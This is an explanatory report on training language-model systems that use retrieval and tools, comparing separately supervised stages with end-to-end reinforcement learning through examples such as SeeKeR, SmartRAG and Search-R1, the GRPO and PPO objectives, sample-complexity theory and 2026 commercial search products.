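# Modular and End-to-End Training of Language-Model Systems with Retrieval and Tools

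## What the stages are and what it means to train them together

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold a lot of general knowledge, but nothing about events after training ended and nothing from a company's private records. Developers therefore connect the model to outside tools such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. This is called tool use, and the search version is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

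A system must do several jobs to answer a user's question, and developers disagree about how to train it to do them. Some train it for each job separately, using examples of that job. Others train one model on the whole process and reward it only for a correct final answer. Others keep separate components but train them on a shared result. The disagreement is hard to follow at first because "modular" and "end-to-end" each have several meanings.

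### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks for the founding year of the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. The system first makes the *retrieval decision*, which is whether to answer from the model's weights or look something up. If it looks something up, the next stage is *query formulation*. The user's wording makes a mediocre query because a page that names the publisher may not mention when the publisher was founded. "Publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine" is better. In the *retrieval* stage, the program around the model passes that query to the *retriever*, the component that takes a query and returns passages from a collection. One of the passages names the Massachusetts Medical Society as the publisher.

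The model now makes the retrieval decision again, with the passage added to its input. The year is still missing, so the model writes a new query about the society's founding, and the retriever returns a passage with the date 1781. In the last stage, *answer generation*, the *generator* (the language model that writes the answer from the question and the passages) replies "1781". A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its reasoning, queries, passages and answer. An *interface* is whatever one stage passes to the next, such as a query string or a list of passages.

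Any stage can cause a wrong answer. The model might skip the search and produce a wrong year from memory. It might search for the founding of the journal, which would turn up 1812. The retriever might miss the right page, or the generator might copy the wrong date from it. A user who sees only the answer can't tell these failures apart. A correct answer can also hide a retrieval failure. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reports that, on one standard test set, its system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. The generator must have drawn on its own weights for at least part of those answers.

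Not every system has all four stages. The one that Lewis and colleagues built retrieves for every input and uses the input itself as the query, so it has no retrieval decision or query formulation. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent that searches for up to 40 turns and then submits a set of at most 30 documents instead of an answer. The stages can also be divided differently. A preprint, *A Survey of LLM-Powered Question Answering Through the Lens of Query Processing* (2026), counts five, partly because it separates the choice of operations from the choice of the source or tool that carries them out. This report uses four because developers have built a separately trained component for each.

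### Calculators and databases

A model calls a calculator in the same steps as it runs a search. It decides whether to call, writes the arguments and uses the result. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) puts several tools into one text format, with the tool's name followed by its input and output. In one example, the model is writing a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants who passed a test. It writes a calculator call with the input 400 / 1400, the program inserts the result 0.29, and the model continues with "29%". A Wikipedia search uses the same format, with a search term as the input. The prompt in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025) also covers a calculator, Wikipedia search and a translator, and its first instruction is to decide between the model's own knowledge and a tool.

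With a database, the model might receive a customer's question about a late parcel and write a structured request containing the name of a lookup tool and the order number. The company's code runs the lookup and sends the record back, and the model writes the reply. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models and adds that the model decides by default whether to call a tool, but a developer can require a call, name the tool or forbid calls. A developer can therefore put the retrieval decision in ordinary code even when a single model writes both the request and the reply.

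Whether to train a tool together with the model that uses it is mostly a question about search. Most modern retrievers have learned from data what counts as a relevant passage, so a retriever can suit a particular model's queries well or badly. A calculator has nothing to train, and it divides 400 by 1,400 correctly whichever model uses it.

### How the parts learn

Training changes weights in small steps. For each example, a program computes an error and the *gradient*, which gives, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. The program then shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the error.

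*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. To teach query formulation this way, a developer supplies the question about the publisher as the input and a good query as the output, and training makes the model more likely to produce that query. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected around 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based web browser. They then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to issue the same commands as the people in the demonstrations.

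*Reinforcement learning* does not need a correct output for each step. The model attempts the whole task, the attempt receives a numerical score (the *reward*), and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. A model in this role is usually called a *policy* because it chooses the next action, whether a search, a tool call or an answer, given everything so far. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. The simplest version is *exact match* (EM), which gives 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer after normalising case and punctuation, and 0 otherwise; a system's EM score is the share of its answers that score 1. A *process reward* depends on the quality of an intermediate step, such as a query. The reward can also be a trained model's prediction. Nakano and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of answers, about 21,500 pairs in all,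 trained a second model on most of those choices to predict which answer people would prefer, and used its prediction as the reward.

Many recent search agents learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the policy tries the publisher question eight times and gives the correct answer, "1781", twice. The average reward is 0.25, so the two correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below. GRPO also rescales these differences by the spread of the rewards. Training then raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in the two correct attempts, including any pointless query, and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in the other six, including a good query whose results the generator misread. *Credit assignment* is the problem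 of working out which step was responsible for an attempt's success or failure.

The retriever learns differently, because it usually compares *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, such that texts on related matters get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One model, the document encoder, turned every passage d into a vector **d** ahead of time, and the stored vectors form the *index*. When a question q arrives, another model, the query encoder, turns it into a vector **q**, and the score of a passage is the inner product of the two:

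score(q, d) = **q** · **d** = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The retriever returns the highest-scoring passages, in this case five or ten during training. The index makes search fast, but it also makes the retriever harder to train, because any change to the document encoder leaves 21 million stored vectors out of date and they have to be recomputed. Lewis and colleagues judged that the benefit would not justify the extra computation, so they trained the query encoder and left the document encoder and the index unchanged.

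A further obstacle arises when a model writes its query in words. A slight change in a weight either leaves the query the same or swaps one word for another, so there is no gradual change for a gradient to follow. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *Search-R1* that they turned to reinforcement learning partly because earlier methods had this difficulty. Reinforcement learning needs only the reward and the probabilities of the tokens that the policy wrote. The system of Lewis and colleagues avoids the problem because it never writes a query. Its passage scores vary smoothly with the weights of the query encoder, so training can use an error in the answer to adjust the encoder through those scores.

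### Three meanings of "modular"

People who call a system modular may mean that it runs in separate steps, with a visible output between them, such as a query or a list of passages. They may instead mean that its parts have separate weights, so an engineer can replace one, or that each part has its own training signal, as when the query writer learns from good queries and the generator from good answers. A *module* in the full sense has its own inputs, outputs, weights and training signal, and can be replaced or retrained alone.

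Systems often have some of these properties without the others. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) calls one model three times in a row, to write a query, pick out the relevant text and respond, and trains it for each task on separate supervised data. The steps and training signals are separate, but the weights are shared. *SmartRAG* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses a single set of weights for the retrieval decision, the query and the answer, but trains them by reinforcement learning with one reward for the run as a whole. It does not train its retriever, the Bing search engine.

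Search agents described as "end-to-end" typically keep the retriever fixed. Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *CoSearch*. They add a second model that reorders the retriever's results and train it together with the agent, but they still keep the embedding-based retriever fixed. *Agentic-R* (2026) does train the retriever, but alternates between the two, keeping the retriever fixed while the agent learns and then training the retriever on the agent's trajectories.

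*End-to-end training* is therefore best defined as using one signal, computed from the final answer, to adjust all the stages that are trained, though some stages may not be trained at all. *Joint training* is the narrower term for training two or more modules at the same time on a shared signal while they remain separate modules. The literature does not use the terms this consistently. Gao and colleagues describe "jointly" optimising what is mostly one model, and Lewis and colleagues call their two-part system "end-to-end".

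| Position | Steps at run time | Weights | Training signal | Example | Untrained in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | Separate | Usually separate, sometimes shared | One for each stage | Shuster and colleagues | Search engine |
| One policy | Separate | Shared by decision, query and answer | One, from the final answer | Gao and colleagues | Search engine |
| Separate parts, shared result | Separate | Separate | Shared, sometimes with an extra one for a single part | Zeng and colleagues | Embedding-based retriever |

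The run-time column is the same in every row. A product that shows its searches one by one could have been trained in any of these ways, and users can't tell which from the display. The positions differ somewhat in their weights and most in their training signal.

### From RAG to trained search agents

The 2020 system was small by later standards, with a generator of 400 million weights. It still scored 44.5 on exact match on Natural Questions, a common test of factual questions, while a model with 11 billion weights and no retrieval scored 34.5. The retriever ran once per question, and the generator used whatever passages it returned.

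WebGPT, a year later, let the language model choose its searches. The model could send a query to Bing, click on a link, scroll, quote a passage for later use, or stop browsing and write the answer. Nakano and colleagues already spoke of improving retrieval and answering "in an end-to-end fashion", and they tried reinforcement learning with a reward at the end of each run. The gain was modest, with people preferring the largest model trained this way to the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time. When the imitation-trained model instead produced 64 answers and the reward model picked the best, people preferred the result 68% of the time, and the team presented this version as its best.

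For the next few years, most search agents relied on prompts or supervised examples. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) gives the same chronology. During this period, Schick and colleagues developed Toolformer, which avoided most of the human labelling. Their model generated tool calls inside ordinary text, a program ran them, and the researchers kept only the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then trained the model on those calls.

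Reinforcement learning came back in 2024 and 2025. In February 2025, OpenAI announced its research agent in *Introducing deep research* (2025). OpenAI attributes the agent's ability to "end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks". According to the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the underlying model was an early version of the company's reasoning model o3, optimised for web browsing. Search-R1 followed in March. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) credits it and a contemporary, R1-Searcher, as the first open search agents for question answering to learn by reinforcement from a final-answer reward, and supposes that closed systems such as OpenAI's did so earlier. However, Gao and colleagues had used such a reward in 2024, with a small penalty for each search. But their main experiments allowed only one search per question, whereas the agents of 2025 could search, read and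 search again.

Within months, *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) challenged the assumption that rewarding the final answer also teaches a model to search well. *QAgent* (2025) presented a trained search component that works with different search engines and generators, which restores much of the older modularity. The 2026 work on training rankers and retrievers alongside the agent is another response to the same generation of systems.

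Commercial products now mix the approaches. Anthropic says it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories with certain standard tools, such as a text editor and a web browser, and that Claude calls these more reliably than equivalent tools designed by customers. But customers' own tools account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic. Claude sees only those tools' descriptions and outputs, not their code, which customers can rewrite at any time.

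## The case for separate stages

A company that builds a search assistant often controls only some of its parts. It may keep its own documents and index but rent the language model from one firm and web search from another. Much of the case for training the stages separately is based on this arrangement, because the company can't train a part whose weights it can't change. Another argument is mathematical and concerns how much data a system needs when it learns from intermediate steps as well as from answers.

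### Engineering reasons

The most obvious obstacle to end-to-end training is a generator that the developer can use only through a provider's API. The developer has no access to the weights or gradients, so unless the provider sells fine-tuning, the developer can't use a reward to change how the generator reads a passage. The developer can still train a query writer or a ranker by scoring it on the generator's answers, as in some systems that judge separate parts by a shared result.

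The index is an obstacle even for a developer who owns every part of the system, because training the document encoder means recomputing the stored vectors. Suppose a group of machines encodes 1,000 passages a second. Encoding the 21 million passages that Lewis and colleagues used would take almost six hours, and a training run that changed the document encoder 1,000 times would need 1,000 such rebuilds to keep the index exact. A developer can rebuild less often, but then the system trains on search results that its current encoder would not produce. Changing the encoder in a deployed system also requires a new index, because vectors from the old and new encoders are not comparable. Engineers can't update the index gradually, so they have to build a complete second one and switch over.

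Having to rebuild the index is a good reason to keep the document encoder fixed, as most search agents do. According to *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), the number of candidates the retriever considers and the text it returns also generally stay fixed. But the work of rebuilding an index is irrelevant to whether the query writer and the generator should be trained together.

A more direct reason for separate training is that some stages have their own labels. Public datasets pair questions with the passages that answer them, and researchers have paid people to write search queries. With a label, training can correct a bad query by showing a better one, which an outcome reward can't do. But the decision to retrieve has no universal label, because it depends on what the particular model already knows. Labels are also hard to get when a request has many good results, as a request for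 an outfit does. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Property-Aligned Fan-Out Retrieval via RL-Compiled Diffusion*, point out that collecting labels for such requests is costly, subjective and often infeasible.

Separate parts are also easier to upgrade. If the interface is a short query in ordinary words, an engineer can swap one search engine for another without changing the rest of the system. Shuster and colleagues give this as a reason for their own design. Commercial search engines have had years of tuning and already index the latest news, while a research team that builds its own retriever starts almost from scratch and typically ends up with a fixed collection that goes out of date. They also acknowledge that search engines are designed for the few words a person would type, although a longer query or a vector from a machine could carry much more of the conversation.

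Caching and access control both happen at the interface between stages. When two questions lead to the same query, the system can reuse the stored results. The cache has to respect user permissions, or one employee's search could expose a file to another. Before the generator sees any passage, ordinary code can remove documents the user may not read, so the generator can't leak them. If a developer instead trains a document's contents into the weights, they are there for every user. However, these benefits require the steps to be separate only at run time. An agent trained end to end also sends its queries through a search tool, and the code around that tool can cache and filter in the same way.

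Much the same is true of cost and delay. A developer can cap the number of searches, the number of passages or the length of the answer. Perplexity, an AI search company, charges developers half a cent for each web search and a twentieth of a cent for each page its software fetches, so capping searches also caps spending. But a fixed cap treats easy and hard questions alike. Databricks trained its search model, *Adaptive Instructed-Retriever*, by reinforcement learning with a penalty for every step. By varying the penalty, the company can train several models and choose the one with the right balance of speed and quality. It reports 5.8 seconds per question, less than half the time that Claude Sonnet 5 took for similar quality. Separate weights add the option of giving each stage a model of its own size, such as a small one for queries and a large one for answers.

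### SeeKeR, an early modular design

SeeKeR, which Shuster and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research in 2022, is a clear example of separate supervision. The system is now dated, since its chat version had 2.7 billion weights and competed with chatbots of the same period.

SeeKeR uses one transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, for all three of its passes, and a marker in the input sets the task for each. In the search pass, the model reads the conversation and writes a query. Bing returns documents, and a program keeps the top five that also appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the knowledge pass, the model reads those documents and copies the most relevant phrase or sentences. In the response pass, it reads the conversation and the copied text and writes the reply. The model isn't trained to decide whether to search. Shuster and colleagues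 mention such training as possible future work, because their model sometimes recited facts when a person wanted to chat.

Each pass learned from its own examples. The search pass learned from 42,306 queries that people had written during 8,614 conversations. The knowledge pass learned from question-answering datasets and from conversations in which someone had marked the source sentence. In MS MARCO, a large question-answering dataset, people had written the answers in their own words, so there was no source sentence to copy. The team replaced each answer with the most similar sentence from the documents and discarded the example if the two overlapped too little, which left 281,658 of 808,731 examples. No collection of human queries existed for a second version of SeeKeR, which continues ordinary text instead of chatting, so the team trained it mainly to predict the titles of web pages instead.

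The response pass was trained on conversations with the correct knowledge already in the input. This teaches the model to use the knowledge it is given, but in real use that knowledge is whatever the knowledge pass copied. Shuster and colleagues found that replies went wrong when the copied text was wrong. In one conversation, the model took the film director Wong Kar-wai's birth year from the film database IMDb, but Wikipedia lists a different year.

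To test the chat version, crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each model and rated every turn. They judged 44% of SeeKeR's turns both knowledgeable and engaging, against 22% for BlenderBot 2 and 29% for BlenderBot 1, two earlier Facebook chatbots. BlenderBot 2 also searches the internet, but it writes its reply from the documents without first picking out the relevant text. SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2 made factual errors at nearly the same rate, in 3.9% and 4.2% of turns respectively.

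Part of SeeKeR's lead could have come from its different initial training, but SeeKeR still compared well when the team gave BlenderBot 2 the same initial training. The remaining possible explanations are the extra knowledge step and the separate supervision, and these ratings can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would require training the same three passes on the final reply alone.

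Using separate weights for each pass made little difference, though. For the text-continuation task, the team also trained three separate models, one for each pass. When given the correct document, the largest set of three had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 8.4. The single shared model scored 8.5 with a third as many weights, and its text overlapped slightly more with the real continuation.

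SeeKeR's visible steps made it easy to test each part separately. On a set of conversations with known sources, perplexity was 15.2 when SeeKeR used the search engine, 12.7 when the team supplied the right documents, and 8.6 when they supplied the right sentence. Supplying the sentence accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that the knowledge pass was the weaker part, although the right sentence also reveals what the human speaker chose to talk about.

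The team could also change one stage without retraining anything. When they tested the text version on news from January 2022, they added "January 2022" to every query. The share of completions with false information fell from 58% to 51%, and the share about recent events rose from 15% to 19%. However, the share that made sense as a continuation also fell, from 77% to 71%.

### How much data each approach needs

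The mathematical argument comes from research on self-driving cars. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, claim that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one that designers have divided into meaningful parts.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's reasoning is mostly about proving that a system is safe. If a car fails in one case out of a million, a tester has to watch about a million cases to see a single failure. Distinguishing a failure rate of ε from one of 2ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε. They expect that training an end-to-end system to that standard would take several orders of magnitude more examples.

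Now suppose the car has a camera detector and a radar detector, and it overlooks a vehicle only if both of them miss it. Then

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(camera misses) · P(radar misses)

where c is 1 if the two detectors fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. Suppose neither detector misses anything in a million test cases. By the paper's formulas, with 95% confidence, each detector's failure rate is below about 15 in a million. If c is 1.1, the rate at which both fail is below about 2.4 in ten billion. A tester who recorded only whether the whole system failed would get a bound of about 12 in a million from the same million cases. Every further independent detector multiplies the bound by another small number, which is where the exponential gap comes from.

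The result depends on strong assumptions. A part of the car that guards against some accident must fail only when all of its components fail, and those failures must be nearly independent. The car must also almost never fail while all its parts are working. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. It must also be possible to tell when each component has failed. The independence assumption is the hardest to check, because estimating c would require many cases in which both detectors failed, and the design is supposed to make those extremely rare.

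Search systems mostly have the opposite structure, in which a failure at one stage can spoil the answer. For the medical journal's publisher, a bad query or a misread passage would be enough. If four stages each fail 5% of the time, independently, and any failure ruins the result, the system fails about 19% of the time. The argument applies better to a system that runs a keyword search and an embedding search side by side and loses a passage only if both miss it, though a vague query could still cause both to miss it.

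In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) directly compared the two ways of training. Each example was a group of k small images, each containing one straight line. A line sloping upwards counted as +1 and a line sloping downwards as −1, and the correct answer was the product of all k numbers. One network scored each image and another combined the scores. In the end-to-end version, the networks learned only from the product. In the decomposed version, they also learned from the label of each image.

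The decomposed version quickly found a good solution at every group size. The end-to-end version succeeded with one or two images but made no progress with three, even after 20,000 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the decomposed version. It failed because changing any one label reverses the product. While the network is still guessing the labels of the other images, the final answer carries almost no information about whether its label for a given image is right. For a simplified version of the task, the researchers proved that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as k grows. They describe this as an optimisation problem, separate from how many examples a system needs.

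A product of signs is close to the worst case for learning from final answers, because getting two of three steps right brings no reward. Search is usually easier to learn this way. A better query generally raises the chance of a correct answer, even with a mediocre generator, and a language model can already do a fair job at every stage before this training starts. The experiment represents long tasks better. If a question needs ten correct searches in a row and the policy never completes them all, every attempt scores zero and the policy has no better attempt to learn from.

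Recent theory about language models finds a gap smaller than the exponential one. In this theory, a model reaches an answer in T steps, applying the same rule at each step. One learner sees every step of the training examples, and another sees only the question and the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples need not grow with T for the learner that sees every step, provided the set of possible rules is not too flexible. For the learner that sees only answers, the number grows at most in proportion to T. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a worst case in which this growth is unavoidable. It also cites simple rules that a computer can learn efficiently from the steps but, under standard assumptions, not from answers alone.

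*Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) puts a ceiling on the gap. Let n be the number of fully worked examples that are enough to reach an error rate of ε/24. For a chain of M yes-or-no steps, a learner that sees only answers can reach an error rate of ε with at most

(40M / ε) · (1 + n)

examples. That can still be a very large number. With 1,000 steps and a target error of 10%, the factor in front is 400,000. But doubling the length of the chain only doubles it.

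Supervising the steps can also be wasteful. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules that are arbitrarily hard to learn but whose second step always outputs zero. Learning the individual step takes many examples, even though learning the final answer takes none. The equivalent in search would be collecting thousands of ideal queries for questions that the generator can already answer from its weights.

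All these results are stated in numbers of examples, but some examples cost more than others. A question with a known answer is usually much cheaper to obtain than a record of the right queries and passages, so a method that needs ten times as many examples could still cost less. The theoretical case for separate supervision is strongest when tasks are long and correct steps are cheap to label.

### What current products do

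Many products in 2026 run in separate stages. Companies publish much less about how they trained those stages.

The French company Mistral sells a retrieval layer as a separate component. Mistral's *Introducing Agentic Search*, from August 2026, describes five tools that work on top of a customer's existing index and let a model search the collection, open a document, move to a page, read it, or look for a pattern in the text. In one example, the task is to find total US defence spending across all the months of 1953. A single search finds figures only for January to June. With the new tools, the model searches again, finds a bulletin from February 1954 and reads the page that lists all twelve months. Mistral emphasises that the tools run inside a customer's own security boundaries and need no fine-tuning.

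By Mistral's own measurements, accuracy on FinanceBench, a test on financial filings, rose to 86%, from 26.7% for a system that searches once and then has to answer. On OfficeQA Pro, which has many questions about tables spread over several documents, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 51.9% against the same kind of system. These results show that a better interface can help a great deal without retraining the model. They are not evidence against end-to-end training, because the model may have already learned to use search tools this way before it was connected to Mistral's tools.

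OpenAI's *Web search* also doesn't show whether the model was trained in separate stages. It explains that a developer can turn on the search tool by adding a line to the request, with an example for GPT-6 Astra, but this setting controls the deployed product. OpenAI's 2025 research agent used a browsing tool too, and the company says the agent learned through end-to-end reinforcement learning.

Google's Retrieve-for-Train is easier to classify because Jiang and colleagues describe its training. It handles broad requests that call for a set of results, such as an outfit or a music playlist. A language model turns the request into several narrower queries, and a fixed retriever runs each one. The model learns by reinforcement learning, but the reward depends on the retrieved set, and no generator writes an answer. For open-ended requests, 60% of the reward depends on whether the queries stay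 close to items in the database, 20% on the variety of the results, and 20% on their fit with the original request.

The language model is too slow to run for every user, so Jiang and colleagues use it to produce training examples for a smaller model. The smaller model generates all the search vectors in one pass, which cuts the delay by a factor of about ten. In a fashion test, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters found on average 10.1% of the items in a reference outfit before training and 20.9% afterwards. The smaller model found 16.5%, so it kept about 60% of the gain. Google Research promoted the method for AI search in *Bypassing inference bottlenecks* in September 2026. The published tests used a fashion benchmark and a private music dataset, so they are not evidence that Google Search uses the method.

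Perplexity's system has more separate pieces at run time than it used to. Its older Sonar models take a question, search the web and return an answer. Perplexity still supports them but steers new projects towards its Agent API, in which a model plans a task, searches, fetches pages and can run code, and the developer can inspect the intermediate results. The Decoder's *Perplexity's Search as Code lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes a related change, in which Perplexity split its search engine into functions such as retrieving, filtering, removing duplicates and reranking, and the model writes a program that combines them.

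Perplexity has merged training stages. Aravind Srinivas, its chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that a new model based on Qwen had learned search and tool calls together. This allowed the company to combine the part that chooses tools with the part that writes the summary, which were separate in its earlier models. He said the new model already served a significant share of daily traffic and would soon serve all default traffic. PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers* reports that the company's training starts with supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning that rewards correctness and user preference.

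Srinivas says the model beats GPT and Claude Sonnet models on cost efficiency for Perplexity's queries. He doesn't say how much of that advantage came from merging the two parts rather than from the rest of the training. The Agent API also offers other companies' models. Perplexity can't change the weights of those models, so their generators remain separate from the search functions.

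## The case for training one policy on the final answer

Training the stages separately requires a correct output for each one, but the right retrieval decision depends on the model. Gao and colleagues argue that it also depends on what the retriever can find, since searching a collection that lacks the answer does not help. A label that suits one combination of model and retriever may therefore be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues criticise an earlier system, Self-RAG, for taking its labels from GPT-4, because a smaller model may need retrieval for questions that GPT-4 can answer without it.

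Queries have a similar problem, since a good query has to suit the search engine in use. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite questions as queries for Bing. Compared with searching for the original questions, this improved the answers on one test set but made them slightly worse on two others. GPT-4's queries were reasonable, but it had never been given Bing's results for them.

Gao and colleagues therefore train all these choices together, so that each stage can adapt to the others.

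### SmartRAG

In SmartRAG, the policy reads the question and any search results so far. Its first output token means either "retrieve" or "answer", and the text after it is the query or the answer. After a retrieve token, the program sends the query to Bing, adds the snippets from the top four results to the policy's input and calls the policy again. Once the policy reaches the search limit (one in the main experiments), the program forces it to answer.

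An ordinary language model doesn't reliably write in this format, so training begins with a supervised warm-up. Each question yields three examples. One gives the reference answer directly, one issues a search query written by GPT-3.5, and one gives the reference answer after the search results. In an improved warm-up, the researchers check whether the model can already answer the question, at least partly. If it can, they keep only the direct answer. Otherwise, they keep only the two search examples.

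The improved warm-up labels the retrieval decision using the model's own answers. So useful labels for this stage can exist, as long as someone makes them for the particular model. But these labels don't account for the retriever, so they train the model to search for everything it doesn't know, including things Bing can't find.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts all three skills together. Gao and colleagues use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which resembles GRPO but compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. The reward at each step is

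r = EM + F1, if the policy answers

r = −0.2, if the policy searches

F1 gives partial credit for words that the answer shares with the reference, and equals 1 for a perfect match. A correct answer scores 2, a completely wrong one scores 0, and each search lowers the total by 0.2.

An invented example shows what this reward teaches. Let p₀ be the chance of a correct answer without searching and p₁ the chance after one search. Leaving aside partial credit and the discount that training applies to later rewards, the policy can expect 2p₀ if it answers directly and 2p₁ − 0.2 if it searches. Searching pays when

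2p₁ − 0.2 > 2p₀, or p₁ − p₀ > 0.1

Searching is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a large model gives the founding year of the Massachusetts Medical Society correctly 88% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after searching a medical archive. It should answer from memory, which earns 1.76 on average, compared with 1.70 for searching. A small model that improves from 30% to 85% should search, which earns 1.50 instead of 0.60. If the same small model is connected to a collection of product manuals, searching might only raise its accuracy from 30% to 32%, so it should answer from memory. The policy learns which option earns more by trying both during training, so nobody has to estimate these probabilities in advance.

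The policy did learn something like this. Gao and colleagues used Flan-T5 large, a small language model from Google, and sorted the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, by whether a search would help. The policy searched for 11% of the questions it could answer unaided, 43% of those that needed a search, and 29% of those it got wrong even after searching. It searched most often when a search was needed, but still skipped the search for more than half of those questions.

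The results were clearer on three multiple-choice tests where searching Bing barely helped. SmartRAG never searched on these tests. SKR, an earlier method that trains a classifier on whether the model knows the answer, searched for 84% of the questions in a Chinese medical exam and scored 31.9%, compared with 33.3% for SmartRAG. One would expect SKR to make such unhelpful searches, because its labels don't reflect whether the retriever can find anything useful.

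SmartRAG's lead in overall answer quality is small. With Llama-2 7B, its EM averaged 36.3 over three test sets, against 34.5 for the best baseline that Gao and colleagues describe as separately optimised. With Flan-T5, they report 33.3 against 32.3, although SmartRAG's three scores average 33.9. In both cases the baseline combined a fine-tuned generator with queries from GPT-4, which was prompted but not trained for the task. The comparison therefore can't show whether joint training beats training a query writer and a generator separately.

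Swapping out parts of the trained system shows where the improvement came from. On PopQA, a test about lesser-known people and things, searching with the original questions instead of the system's own queries lowered EM from 42.5 to 39.1. It also lowered recall, here the share of questions whose search results contained the answer, from 52.6% to 50.5%. Restoring the generator from before reinforcement learning lowered EM to 41.0. Both changes had smaller effects on the other two test sets, and on one of them the old generator did slightly better.

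### Search-R1

In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues also let the policy write out its reasoning and search several times.

The prompt instructs the policy to reason whenever it receives new information, and to put any search query between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. The policy writes until it closes one of these pairs. If it has written a query, the program fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts them between a third pair of markers, and lets the policy continue. If the policy stops without a query or an answer, the program inserts a statement that the action was incorrect and that the policy should rethink. The run ends when the policy gives an answer or reaches its action limit.

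The policy is trained without examples of good searches. It is rewarded when its final answer exactly matches the correct one, and gets no extra reward for following the format. Jin and colleagues also avoided a trained reward model, partly because it would require more computation and partly because language models are sensitive to the form of the reward in large-scale reinforcement learning.

They tested both PPO and GRPO. Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*, write out how GRPO scores an attempt. If a group of G attempts at one question earns the rewards R₁ to R_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is

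Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. In the earlier example of two correct attempts out of eight, the mean was 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all eight attempts had failed, or all had succeeded, every reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

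Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let  be the advantage of the whole attempt. Training tries to increase the average of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one update can change the policy. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Once a token in a successful attempt has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective. Both teams also penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

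The retrieved passages are in the same text as the policy's output, but the policy didn't write them. Training on them too would push the policy to imitate or avoid sentences from Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues therefore leave out, or *mask*, the retrieved tokens when they calculate the update. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average EM over seven test sets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it.

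That score of 0.431 came from PPO. GRPO learned faster and scored higher for three of the four models compared, but its rewards could collapse during long training runs. For the model with the best result, GRPO reached only 0.350.

An untrained Qwen model of the same size scored 0.304 when it retrieved once before answering. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason without a search engine scored 0.276. Neither search nor this training was enough by itself, which suggests that the policy learned to use search. The widely quoted 41% improvement is relative to the untrained model with one retrieval, not to separately trained modules.

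During training, the policy's responses got shorter for about 100 steps as it dropped filler words. Then it began to search more often, and the reward rose substantially. A parallel project from the same month, *ReSearch* (2025), also used GRPO without supervised reasoning steps. In the comparison by Liang and colleagues, the two methods scored almost the same on a 3-billion-parameter base model, at 0.319 for ReSearch and 0.312 for Search-R1.

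### Data without labelled steps

Search-R1 removes the need for people to write good searches, but it still needs suitable questions with reliable answers. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates that questions in the two datasets Jin and colleagues used to train Search-R1 need only about one or two searches each. A policy can't learn to conduct a long investigation from questions like these.

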